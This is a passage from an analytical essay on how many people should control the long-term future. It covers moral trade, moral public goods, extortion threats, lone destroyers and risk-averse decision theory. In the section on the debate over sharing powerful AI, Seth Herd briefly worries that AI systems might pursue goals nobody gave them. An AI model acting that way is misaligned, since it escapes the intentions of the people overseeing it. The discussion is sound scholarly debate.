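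The second part concerns what people would have done anyway. Paul might have given up meat that year without the deal, in which case Victoria paid for nothing. Ord thinks contract law can't help with this, and an unbreakable contract wouldn't either, because Paul would keep his promise whether or not he would have given up meat anyway. Paid promises can also reward bad behaviour, since someone indifferent to animals might start eating meat in the hope that others would pay him to stop. A controller could likewise announce plans for something the altruists would hate, which comes close to extortion (see *Threats and destructive actors when many hold power*).

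Moral principles can prevent trade too. Someone might agree that buying carbon offsets improves the world but still think it wrong to buy them. Yet firm principles can also make someone a better trading partner. Ord notes that a person who thinks it wrong to break a promise is easy to trust. Under most forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, people should break a deal if nobody could punish them and their reputation wouldn't suffer.

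Bargaining power affects who gets the gains from trade. The utilitarians with 1% of every galaxy would accept any offer that left them with more than 1%. If the majority bargained as a single bloc and had even a faint wish for more galaxies, it could demand 90% of them. The utilitarians would still be better off agreeing, but their score would be about 10% instead of almost 100%. If billions of people sold their claims separately, competition would keep the price low. Trade therefore works best when those who control what the altruists want are numerous and don't act together, as in Forethought's auction.

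The timing of deals may also matter. Forethought mostly imagines deals made before humans settle space widely, as contracts about resources that nobody has reached yet. One advantage of early deals is that people who don't yet know what they will value after long reflection might agree to follow whatever a widely accepted process of reflection recommends, but refuse once they knew that the result went against them. An early deal also protects rare views from losing their resources before anyone wants to trade.

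All of this assumes that people are allowed to buy and do what they value. A majority could forbid it, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to rich countries' bans on psychedelic drugs. Tomasik recommends encouraging compromise through moral tolerance, democracy, social stability and global governance. These could protect existing gains from trade, but they wouldn't create gains between views that have nothing to offer each other.

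### Which moral views trade can satisfy

If nobody carries out value-destroying threats, Forethought expects trade and compromise to lead to a mostly great future unless the correct moral view is linear.

The easiest case is a view that subtracts the bad from the good and then caps the total, because people who hold it could probably get close to the cap even as a small minority. Forethought is also optimistic about views that cap value but count good and bad separately, as long as no one makes threats. This seems too optimistic, because on such a view, a tiny share of harm can spoil a future. People who hold it would have to buy off or outlaw nearly everyone who might cause serious suffering for any reason, including owners of badly treated digital servants.

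On a linear view, a mostly great future is plausible only if that view is unusually resource-compatible with other people's views, and Forethought thinks two linear views seldom are. In the model of altruists and rivals, the expected score exceeds 0.5 only if altruists are more common than rivals. A linear view can gain enormously from trade with people who are easy to satisfy, but very little from trade with other linear views. So the value of broad control on a linear view depends mostly on how many controllers want as much as they can get. A future that scored 10% would still be far better than what plain averaging would give if altruists were one in 10,000.

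Someone who doesn't know which view is correct has a further reason to favour trade. The views that are easiest to satisfy require only a small fraction of the universe, and using that fraction to satisfy them would lose almost no value on a linear view. Forethought recommends doing this. Under broad control, people who hold the easily satisfied views could secure that fraction for themselves, whereas under one-person rule they would depend on the ruler's generosity.

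## Goods that many people each value a little

Controllers who all want as much of the universe as possible gain little from trading with each other, because hardly any use of a galaxy is close to ideal for several of them at once. They could gain far more from trade if they all cared slightly about the same thing in addition to their separate projects.

Economists first noticed this in charity. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Milton Friedman (1962) observed that if poverty distresses him, he benefits from its relief whoever pays for it. Many people might therefore be willing to give "provided everyone else did", but not otherwise. Neighbours in a small town can press each other to give, but this is much harder in a large society, so Friedman accepted state action against poverty. Hochman and Rodgers (1969) modelled the idea in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*. Mutt earns $10,000, Jeff earns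 $3,000, and Mutt is happier when Jeff has more, so a transfer can make both better off. With only two people, Mutt would probably hand over the money himself, but with millions of Mutts, each would rather leave it to the others.

In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) imagines a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together. A dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself. He therefore values donating a dollar only a hundredth as much as keeping it, so he won't donate. But a tax that takes a dollar from every noble gives the peasants $1,000, which each noble values at ten times the dollar he paid, so all the nobles would vote for it.

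A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, that benefits each of them no matter who pays for it, and that nobody wants enough to pay for alone.

### Why a ruler and a crowd with the same values spend differently

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the idea to the long-term future. In its opening example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with something they all value, such as happy civilisations. Each person values the shared good a thousandth as much as simulations of themselves, and doesn't value simulations of anyone else. If they act separately, they all simulate themselves. If they agree to fill every galaxy with the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, a thousandfold gain.

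The fuller example includes ordinary needs. Each person's satisfaction is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is what they spend on basics such as food and shelter, y is what they spend on private projects, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. All amounts are in dollars. There is $100 trillion to spend, and under broad control 10 billion people hold $10,000 each.

| | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
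|---|---|---|---|
| Single ruler | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

When someone spends x dollars on basics, an extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x) to their satisfaction. This falls to 0.025, the value of a dollar spent on private projects, when x reaches 400. A dollar spent on the shared good adds only 5 × 10⁻¹², so the ruler spends $400 on basics and everything else on private projects. Ten billion people acting separately face the same comparison, so each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on private projects.

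If people coordinate so that everyone contributes whenever one person does, each dollar a person gives adds $10 billion to the shared good, which is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to each person. That is twice the value of a dollar spent on a private project, so nobody funds private projects. Each person buys basics only until their marginal value, 1/(2√x), falls to 0.05, at $100, and gives the remaining $9,900 to the shared good. Each person's satisfaction rises from 260 to 505.

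Everyone in this example, including the ruler, has the same values, and anyone with sole power would neglect the shared good. The result is therefore the same whoever wins, unlike in the coin example, where one-person rule was a gamble because nobody knew whose values would win. If the shared good is also the best use of resources, broad control with coordination scores 99% and one-person rule scores close to zero, so concentrating control lowers the mean.

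### How many people it takes

Suppose a dollar of the shared good is worth m times as much to each person as a dollar spent on their best private project. If N people each contribute a dollar, together they fund N dollars of the good, which is worth N × m to each of them. Contributing together is worthwhile only if N × m is at least 1, so N must be at least 1/m.

In the fuller example, m is 5 × 10⁻¹² divided by 0.025, or one five-billionth, so the deal needs five billion people. If four billion people shared the $100 trillion, the shared good would get nothing, and if six billion did, it would get about 98% of the money.

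Nobody has measured m for these goods. Forethought guesses that it lies between one in a million and 1, with every order of magnitude equally likely. On that guess, ten controllers have a 17% chance of being enough, a thousand have a 50% chance, and a million are almost certainly enough. Forethought doubts that m is much below one in a million, because it's hard to tell an extremely weak preference from none, and because people who care so little about the common good could probably make a better deal with a smaller group.

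The headcount can mislead if some people own much more than others. If a flat tax funds the good, someone who holds a share s of all resources gets 1/s dollars of the good for every dollar they pay, so the tax benefits them only if s is no greater than m. If m is one in a thousand, an owner of 1% of everything gets $100 of the good per dollar, values that $100 at ten cents, and votes against the tax. The others could still tax him or go ahead without him, but a society in which a few people owned nearly everything would fund little of the good, however many citizens it had.

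### Getting people to pay

Everyone in the fuller example does better if the good is funded, but someone who kept their money while everyone else paid would do better still, with a satisfaction of 755 instead of 505. Taxation forces these free-riders to pay. Forethought initially hoped that very advanced AI might make force unnecessary by making it easy to write contracts that nobody can break, but later became sceptical.

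A contract could be written to take effect only if everyone who cares about the good signs it. Nobody could then free-ride, but a single stubborn or confused person could block it. A contract that needs only 90% of them to sign can survive a few refusals, but then each person may refuse to sign, hoping that enough others will.

Suppose a thousand people each value a dollar spent on the good 1% as much as a dollar spent on their private projects, and each can promise $1 if at least 900 sign. If the contract succeeds, every signer gets at least $9 worth of the good for $1. Forethought calculates that if everyone is equally likely to sign, and nobody can do better by changing their own odds, each signs with probability of about 89.5%. The contract then goes through only about a third of the time. Nobody signing is also a stable outcome, because one person signing alone would change nothing.

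Larger populations make this worse when the gain per person stays the same. With 100 million people and m at one in 100,000, success would give everyone about $900 worth of the good for $1. But if the contract had an even chance of succeeding, one signature would decide the result only about one time in 7,500. Signing would be worth about 12 cents on average and cost about 50 cents, so people would drop out and the contract would almost never succeed. With m at one in a thousand, the gain is a hundred times larger, and Forethought puts the chance of success at 99%.

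Other schemes have similar trouble. A contract could pay signers a small sum if it failed, but people would still be tempted mainly by the hope that it will succeed without them. Matching donations requires somebody to supply the matching money. People might also edit their own minds to stop caring about the good, so that whoever designed the contract would have no reason to include them. They would then benefit, by their original standards, from a good that others had paid for. Since everybody has the same incentive, the deal could collapse before anyone proposed it. Forethought thinks a scheme with repeated rounds, in which people can see who has paid so far, might work, but it has spent less time on such schemes.

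For now it favors one government, or a small number of them, with the power to tax people for shared goods they vote for. A future of millions of independent settlements would distribute power widely but have no way to collect these taxes. Social pressure might replace taxes in groups of hundreds or perhaps thousands, but only for goods that people value quite a lot.

Taxes also fall on people who don't value the good. Friedman worried that a majority might tax an unwilling minority for its own benefit, and saw no safeguard except the electorate's self-restraint. A government able to tax every galaxy would also be an obvious target for anyone who wanted sole control.

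### Preferences that change the result

The examples depend on people valuing both private projects and the shared good in proportion to what is spent on them. The table below shows what fraction of all resources goes to the shared good under four kinds of preferences, for a thousand people with equal resources.

| Preferences | Single ruler | 1,000 people, no coordination | 1,000 people who coordinate |
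|---|---|---|---|
| Both linear, with the shared good worth 1% as much | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Satisfaction is √x + 0.1√g | 1% | 0.001% | 91% |
| Private wants stop at one unit each, out of 2,000 units in total | 99.95% | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone gives a fixed 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With square-root utility, a ruler gives more to a shared good than a thousand people acting separately would give in total. He is so rich that more private spending hardly benefits him, while each of them has private wants to satisfy first. Forethought finds that coordination among the thousand more than makes up for this with both square-root and logarithmic utility.

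If private wants have a limit, a sole ruler leaves more for the shared good than a thousand people do. In the third row, each person values the shared good at one two-thousandth of a private unit, so even a thousand people acting together prefer to meet their private wants first. Those wants use up half of all resources, while a ruler needs only one unit for himself. This is the case optimists have in mind, where a sole ruler soon runs out of selfish uses for his wealth.

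The last row may best match how people behave today. Few people give a much larger share of their income after learning that charities are far more effective than they had thought. If people keep to fixed shares, they don't spend more on the shared good when it becomes cheaper, and neither coordination nor the distribution of power affects total spending on it.

### What the shared good turns out to be

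If coordination works, even a weak common preference could attract nearly all spending, so it matters less how selfish people are and much more what they collectively prefer. People might agree to leave vast regions of space untouched, which could be worth nothing, or to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, which would be worse than letting everyone spend the money on themselves. Forethought doubts that harmful goods would dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. Humans might also fund societies of happy humans even though other kinds of mind could flourish more on the same resources.

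People might also pool their money for a good narrower than the one they all share. Suppose a nationalist values private projects at 1, his nation's benefit at 0.01 and the universal good at 0.0001. Pooling with a billion compatriots is worth 10 million to him (a billion × 0.01), while pooling with all ten billion people is worth only 1 million. In general, people prefer the group whose size, multiplied by the value they place on its good, is largest, so the best use of the universe might never be anyone's first choice.

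Uncertainty about the value of the shared good can make broad control a higher-variance bet than one-person rule. Suppose there is an even chance that the good is close to the best use of resources, and that otherwise it is worthless. If ten billion people fund it together, the expected score is about 50%, with a standard deviation of about 50 points. Adding more people doesn't narrow the range because they all fund the same thing. A single ruler who spends everything on himself scores close to zero whether or not the shared good is valuable.

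### Correlated choices

There is an argument that even a dictator with no one to share the cost would fund the shared good. If the universe is very large, it probably contains many beings who make decisions much as he does. The EA Forum's *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes such cooperation as doing what is good for these beings and thereby learning that they do what is good for us.

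The reasoning comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays. Two identical players will choose alike, so each can expect cooperation if they cooperate and betrayal if they betray. Causal decision theory, in its usual form, counts only what an act causes and so recommends betrayal, while evidential decision theory also counts what the act is evidence of and recommends cooperation. Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) lists functional decision theory and some variants of causal decision theory as also recommending cooperation.

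A dictator who reasons this way treats each dollar he spends on the shared good as a sign that similar deciders elsewhere are doing the same, and he values what they all buy. If he spends the dollar on copies of himself, similar deciders probably buy copies of themselves, which he doesn't value unless they are exactly like him. This multiplies the value of spending on the shared good, relative to private spending, by the number of similar deciders who value that good divided by the number who share his private aims. He funds the shared good if this factor is at least 1/m. He has no reason to free-ride, because if he keeps his money, he should expect the others to keep theirs. Forethought thinks the factor could exceed 10³⁰.

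The size of the factor is very uncertain, since each decider counts only to the degree that their choices match his. Suppose a million distant deciders share only his taste for the common good, and a hundred also share his private aims. If all of them were equally similar to him in how they decide, the factor would be about 10,000. If the million were only 1% correlated with him and the hundred fully correlated, it would be about 100, which is too low when m is one in a thousand. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values. The team behind Forethought's essay is divided on how closely private aims and ways of deciding are related.

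A tax would also raise money from people who reject all of these theories. Under one-person rule, these theories would lead to funding for the shared good only if the ruler accepted one of them and thought that enough distant strangers decided as he did.

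## Threats and destructive actors when many hold power

Broad control can do better than simple averaging because people who share power can trade and fund things together. But people who can make deals can also make threats, and a large enough group may include someone who would wreck the future for everyone. Either could give broad control its own risk of very bad outcomes.

### How a threat works

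*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of when threats benefit the people who make them, starts with an example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. If Bob believes her, paying leaves him $9,000 better off than refusing. But once he has refused, pressing the button would only lose Alice money, so she has to find a way to commit in advance to pressing it.

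Suppose Alice has committed to pressing a destructive button, at a cost of $500 to herself, unless Bob pays her $1,000. The threat is worth making if he is more than 33% likely to pay. Now suppose Bob also has a button, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money, and is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would then cost her $2,500, so the threat would be worth making only if he were more than 71% likely to pay.

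Alice can also threaten things that Bob cares about but doesn't own. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over resources, which she will spend on things he doesn't value. Whether he gives in or refuses, the world is worse by his values than if Alice had never existed. A trade, by contrast, leaves both sides better off.

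The law might not help Bob. Forethought notes that legal concepts of blackmail usually depend on harm to the person being threatened, and Alice isn't proposing to harm Bob. Existing legal systems don't rule out every threat of this kind, which suggests that the line may be hard to draw objectively. Writers also publish little about threats because learning about them can make people more likely to use them, so any estimate of how common they would be is mostly guesswork.

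### What threats could cost

Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats in the most harmful way possible and put the other 99% to the best use. If harm and good count equally, the future is worth 99% − 1% = 98% of the best possible value. If harm counts a hundred times as much, the future is worth 99% − 100% = −1%, which is worse than extinction.

When harm weighs w times as much as good, total value reaches zero once threats use up 1/(1 + w) of resources. That is 9% for a weight of ten and 0.1% for a weight of a thousand. These figures favor broad control because they assume that everything else goes perfectly. If the other resources achieve only a tenth of what they could, the threshold for a weight of ten falls to about 1%.

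Bad outcomes could get a high weight even without a special concern about suffering, because some harms might take far fewer resources to produce than any good that would make up for them. Forethought concludes that if executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources, a mostly great future is likely only on views that subtract the bad from the good before applying a cap and don't give the bad much extra weight.

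Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. In the model of altruists and rivals, the altruists' share of the distant galaxies would then shrink no matter how many altruists there were.

Adding controllers adds possible extortionists and victims, but it also adds people who might punish extortion. *Factors of extortion scenarios* predicts that threats would be pointless in a population that never gives in and is quick to retaliate. Since threats waste resources, most people have an interest in suppressing them as long as they don't know whether they would be making or receiving them. But everyone benefits from suppression whether or not they contribute, so people may leave the work to others, and if victims can't coordinate, an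 extortionist can threaten them one at a time.

### One destroyer among many

A controller might also ruin the future without wanting anything from anyone. Forethought calls such people destroyers and adds them to its model of altruists, rivals and easily satisfied people. They needn't be hateful. One might value expanding through space as fast as possible and start a race that wastes most of what it reaches. Another might set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it spread through. A reckless controller might risk this to make a threat believable.

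In the model, a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. If one person in a million is a destroyer, a group of ten thousand controllers has a 99% chance of containing none. That chance falls to 37% with a million controllers and to almost zero with ten million.

If d is the proportion of destroyers, and p and q are the proportions of altruists and rivals, the future's expected value is

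p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)ᴺ − (1 − d − p − q)ᴺ]

The first term in the brackets is the chance that none of the N controllers is a destroyer. The second removes the cases where there are no altruists or rivals either, so nobody uses the distant galaxies. The table assumes, as before, that one person in 10,000 is an altruist and one in 10,000 is a rival.

| Controllers | Expected value, if 1 person in 10,000 is a destroyer | If 1 in a million is | If 1 in 100 million is |
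|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 0.002% | 45% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | practically nil | 18% | 50% |
| 10,000,000 | practically nil | 0.002% | 45% |

The best number of controllers is about 5,500 in the first column, 27,000 in the second and 50,000 in the third. It changes by a factor of only nine when the destroyer rate changes by a factor of 10,000, because it depends mainly on how large the group must be to contain an altruist.

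Destroyers also remove the low variance that made broad control attractive to cautious people. With a million controllers and no destroyers, the standard deviation is only 3.5 points. If one person in a million is a destroyer, the same group has a 63% chance of getting nothing, and the standard deviation rises to about 24 points.

### The best number of controllers

Forethought makes what it calls a wild guess that the destroyer rate is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Under that assumption, the chance of at least one destroyer is about 9% with 10,000 controllers, 31% with 100,000, 56% with a million and 98% with 100 million. Forethought finds that, in this model, adding controllers raises the expected value up to about 10,000 controllers and then lowers it.

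Its overall estimate of the best number of controllers is higher, between 10,000 and a million, because it rates the chance that one person could ruin everything as low and so gives destroyers less weight than the benefits of moral trade, shared goods and better reflection. A rough calculation supports this. If there is only a 10% chance that lone destruction is possible, and the altruist and rival rates are the same as in the table, the expected value peaks at about 49% with 30,000 controllers. It is still 45% with billions of controllers, compared with 0.01% for a single ruler, so having far too many controllers would lose much less value than having far too few.

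Forethought therefore thinks preventing small groups from seizing power is especially important compared with preventing more diffuse concentration, such as rising wealth inequality. The range depends on the same guessed rates as the model without destroyers, and on controllers varying as much as randomly chosen people.

Forethought's best guess is that the optimal number of people in control is above the range its models give. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the tendency of bad people to win it. They also assume that the correct moral view is linear, and Forethought expects that a concave view would probably strengthen the case for including more people. This seems doubtful for views that cap good and bad separately. Such views can favour fewer people in control, because one cruel person could spoil the whole future.

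### The argument that shared power won't last

In a LessWrong debate with cousin_it, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, Seth Herd, who expects secure power to improve most rulers, makes a separate argument against sharing out very powerful AI. A firearm gives each owner a small, fixed amount of power, but AI that could invent weapons and build better AI would give its owner power that kept growing, so a rough balance between owners could vanish quickly.

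Herd's earlier post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, compares a world where many hold power to a one-round prisoner's dilemma with many players. Whoever attacks first probably wins, by hiding while their AI improves itself and its weapons. Decent people would hope for peace, so the first attacker would probably be someone vicious. If so, broad control might lead to rule by one person, selected for ruthlessness, rather than to ruin or a middling future.

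Catching every secret weapons project would require somebody to watch everyone closely, and Herd thinks the watchers would then hold the concentrated power that sharing was supposed to avoid. He also worries that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them, which becomes more likely as more people build them. Without that worry, he says, he would be undecided between concentrating power and spreading it. He isn't arguing against sharing today's AI.

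Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, estimates how long a civilisation could last when several people have the power to destroy it. If E people can each end civilisation, and each has a yearly chance P of doing so, on purpose or by accident, the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology, he counted about 180,000 people who had written at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them could make a civilisation-ending organism and had a one-in-ten-million chance of releasing it in any year, the median survival time would be about 39 years.

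Nobody has shown that such an organism is possible, and the model assumes that an attack never fails. More generally, the model implies that the risk depends on the sum of everybody's chances. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), which extends the model, counts a person who is six times as dangerous as the rest as six people. By the same rule, one fanatic with a 1% yearly chance of ending civilisation adds as much risk as 10,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance each. Because the risk recurs every year, a civilisation hoping to last for millions of years would need to make E × P almost zero.

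### Defence and inspection

Better defences would lower E, since a weapon that others can block would not end civilisation. Cousin_it argues that defences will improve along with weapons. One person's AI could find a cure for a virus that another person designed in a basement, police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone, and governments with stronger AI could detect larger threats. Even now, only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons.

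A commenter on the debate replied that this is a bet that defence will win against every weapon individuals could ever build. If there were ten such weapons, each with an independent 90% chance of an adequate defence, the chance of having adequate defences against all ten would be about 35%. Cousin_it concedes that someone might invent a basement machine for triggering vacuum decay, but thinks stronger AI systems elsewhere might discover the danger first and prevent it. This disagreement is hard to settle because it concerns weapons that nobody has thought of.

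Inspection could work even where defence fails. Forethought thinks destruction by a lone actor is most plausible after people have spread through space, where the actor could prepare in secret. It expects other actors to foresee this and demand binding, verifiable commitments before letting anybody leave the solar system. Inspectors would have to recognise every dangerous activity in advance, but they wouldn't have to work for a single ruler.

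Controllers can also own galaxies and vote on laws without all having weapons or unrestricted use of the most powerful AI. Another commenter on the debate suggested letting everyone use such a system, provided it refuses to help with nuclear or biological weapons, and deciding its other restrictions democratically. Whoever ran the system would be a target for anyone who wanted sole control, so the commenter also wanted to make it much harder for a company, hackers or a head of state to seize it.

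Distance would also help. Sotos recommends treating the inhabitants of separate planets as separate civilisations, because one attack needn't kill them all. Suppose a million controllers live in a hundred isolated regions of 10,000 each, and one person in a million is a destroyer who can ruin only their own region. On average, 99 regions survive, whereas a single connected society of a million has a 37% chance of surviving. Isolation wouldn't protect regions that vacuum decay could reach, and it would make taxes for shared goods harder to collect.

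### A few rivals, or one ruler

Having a few rulers might be more dangerous than having one or many. Cousin_it argues that when several rulers compete, economically or by force, each falls behind if he spends resources on helping ordinary people, so the winners are likely to be those who care least about them. Herd expects the contest to be short, and thinks that even 1% of a fast-growing economy would make everyone better off than people have ever been. Cousin_it replies that competition can use up any amount of resources. Three rulers would also leave few bystanders to unite against one who made threats, while a large society might have many, if they could act together.

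A sole ruler has nobody to race against, but he could be a destroyer himself. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a ruler would ruin everything, taking into account the kind of person who wins sole power. That is about the same risk as 10,000 randomly chosen controllers pose if one person in a million is a destroyer. If the chance is 10%, the top of Herd's range for a very bad outcome under one ruler, it equals the risk from about 105,000 such controllers. Inspection and binding commitments might make the large group safer, but nobody could impose them on the ruler.

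## Risk-averse decision theories and the choice of controller

A 1% chance that a sole ruler would ruin everything only slightly lowers the expected value of his rule if the outcomes in the other 99% look good enough. Someone can accept this calculation and still refuse the risk. Under expected value theory the refusal is a mistake, but several rival theories of rational choice allow it, and they differ on who should control the future.

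### Two kinds of caution

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher called Sheila who gets as much pleasure from her two-hundredth new species as from her first. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve offers more expected pleasure, 50 birds' worth against 49, but choosing the first seems perfectly sensible. Since each new species gives her the same pleasure, diminishing returns can't explain that choice, which instead reflects an aversion to risk in value itself.

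The square-root curve in *How value depends on the share of resources a view controls* describes the other kind of caution, where extra resources add less and less value. People can easily count the same caution twice. Suppose someone thinks a guaranteed quarter of all resources would be exactly as good as an even chance of controlling everything or nothing. They might think value is the square root of the share, so that a quarter of the resources achieves half the value. Or they might think value is proportional to the share, but give an even chance of the best outcome a weight of only a quarter. If they combined both explanations, the gamble would score 0.25, and they would accept a guaranteed sixteenth of the resources in its place, which is a quarter of the share they originally thought was equally good.

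Moorhouse and MacAskill use scores based on gambles, so the scores already include any risk aversion about value. Treating risk aversion separately would require scores from another source, such as a count of happy years of life.

### One choice under several rules

Suppose, using invented numbers, that broad control is certain to achieve 0.3 of attainable value. One-person rule has a 5% chance of a horrific future worth −1, a 55% chance of a future worth 0.1 and a 40% chance of the best future, worth 1. The expected value of one-person rule is 0.05 × (−1) + 0.55 × 0.1 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.405, so someone who maximises expected value would choose it.

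The best-known alternative is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) explains that we can calculate an expected value by starting with the value of the worst outcome, which the chooser is sure to do at least as well as, and adding each successive improvement multiplied by the chance of getting at least that improvement. Buchak's theory replaces that chance, p, with a risk function r(p), the weight the chooser gives to benefits that arrive only in the luckiest fraction p of cases. The function must give no weight to impossible benefits and full weight to certain ones, and it can't fall as p rises. The result is the ordinary expected value if r(p) = p, while a function such as r(p) = p² makes the chooser risk-averse.

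| Part of the gamble | Size | Chance of getting at least this | Chance squared | Adds to expected value | Adds to risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worst outcome | −1 | 100% | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rise from −1 to 0.1 | 1.1 | 95% | 0.9025 | 1.045 | 0.993 |
| Rise from 0.1 to 1 | 0.9 | 40% | 0.16 | 0.360 | 0.144 |
| Total | | | | 0.405 | 0.137 |

A certain 0.3 is worth 0.3 under any risk function, so this cautious person prefers broad control by a wide margin.

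Four fifths of the drop in the gamble's value from 0.405 to 0.137 comes from the best future, whose weight falls from 40% to 16%. The rest comes from the worst outcome, whose weight rises from 5% to about 10%. Even if the horrific future were impossible and the ruler achieved 0.1 instead, the gamble would be worth only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.244, and this person would still refuse it. Someone with this attitude would therefore reject one-person rule mainly because they give little weight to a 40% chance of the best future, whereas people often reject it because of what a tyrant might do.

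Even mild caution leads to the same verdict. With risk functions of the form r(p) = pᵏ, the two options tie when k is about 1.3. That is roughly the caution of a birdwatcher who would give up an even chance of seeing 100 species or none for a guaranteed 40. But the verdict also depends on how much value broad control would achieve. If it achieved only 0.07, as in the break-even calculation, someone with r(p) = p² would choose the ruler, whose value of 0.137 is higher. Only someone with k above about 2.4 would refuse.

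Maximin, the extreme case, gives no weight to any benefit that isn't certain, so the chooser compares only the worst outcomes, −1 for one-person rule and 0.3 for broad control. They would refuse one-person rule even if the chance of a horrific future were one in a trillion. But broad control isn't safe either, because of threats and destroyers. If it too had some tiny chance of a future worth −1, maximin would rank the two regimes equally. Buchak thinks that someone who never drives because of the risk of an accident is coherent but unreasonable.

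Except for maximin, which uses no probabilities, these rules all assume that the probabilities are known. Nobody knows the odds that a sole ruler would be good, though people may be able to give a range. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for such cases, called maxmin expected utility. The chooser judges each option by its lowest expected value across all the sets of probabilities they take seriously. Suppose that the chance of a horrific ruler is between 1% and 10%, the chance of an excellent one is between 20% and 60%, and the rest achieve 0.1. The worst combination, 10% horrific and 20% excellent, gives −0.10 + 0.07 + 0.20 = 0.17, which is below 0.3.

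| Rule | Broad control | One-person rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.3 | 0.405 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 0.3 | 0.137 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = √p (risk-seeking) | 0.3 | 0.641 |
| Maximin | 0.3 | −1 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 0.3 | 0.17 |

The last row changes if we are also unsure about broad control. If its expected value could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, depending on how well people trade, its lowest value is 0.1 and the ruler is preferred. A dislike of unknown odds therefore favours whichever regime we understand better, though nobody has seen either regime.

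### When caution favours extinction

With r(p) = p³, one-person rule in the example scores almost exactly zero, and extinction scores zero. Alarmingly, someone slightly more risk-averse would prefer certain extinction to one-person rule, even though that rule has a 40% chance of leading to the best future.

Pettigrew reaches a similar result for humanity's future as a whole. He considers someone who wants as much human happiness as possible and must choose between two charities. One slightly reduces the risk of extinction, and the other works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity. He assumes that a long happy future has a one-in-100,000 chance and would contain 10¹⁹ years of wonderful life. He also assumes that a long miserable future is a hundred times less likely and would be as bad as the happy one is good. The first charity has far higher expected value.

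Suppose the person is moderately risk-averse, with r(p) = p¹·⁵. The weight on the happy future falls to about one in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable future rises to about one in seven million, more than four times the weight on the happy one. Saving humanity raises the probability of both futures in the same proportion, so this person should support the charity that ends humanity.

This result holds for a wide range of extinction risks. It reverses if great art and knowledge make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good as its pleasure alone would make it, or more than 8 times as good for someone with an exponent of 1.6. Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on the result. Many people will take it as a reason to reject the theory of value he started from, but he remains undecided.

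Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that someone who fears a miserable future should try to prevent misery directly. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift a given amount of probability from a miserable future to a decent one than to extinction. They also doubt that anyone could bring about voluntary extinction, since everyone would have to comply, and they think forced extinction might increase the risk of a miserable future.

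Pettigrew describes a possible future in which people are miserable because a small oligarchy has enslaved them. Preventing anyone from gaining total control would then be one of the direct measures that Kowalczyk and Venkatesh prefer. A cautious person can therefore refuse to bet on a ruler without favouring extinction, provided broad control offers a decent future.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

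Expected value theory can also favour alarming gambles. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) compares saving a hundred lives for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The gamble saves a thousand lives on average, so expected value theory favours it. Many people find this fanatical, meaning that it gives up a certain good for a minuscule chance of an enormous one.

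None of the outcomes in the worked choice is unlikely enough to raise this problem. It does arise for someone who suspects that the best future might be trillions of times better than it seems and that only a ruler with very strange ideas would find it. As the break-even calculation showed, it also arises for someone who thinks there is no limit to how bad a future could be.

Risk aversion reduces the problem but does not remove it. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-trillion chance gets a weight of one in a trillion trillion, so that chance of saving a quadrillion lives is worth only a billionth of a life. But the same chance of saving more than 10²⁶ lives would still beat saving a hundred for certain. Any risk function that gives some weight to every possible outcome has this consequence if value has no upper limit.

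The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that any way of avoiding fanaticism has some unwelcome consequence. Suppose you are certain to get one more happy year of life, and someone offers you a series of trades. Each trade multiplies the number of years by ten and your chance of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you would have about two chances in 10^22 of getting 10^50,000 happy years.

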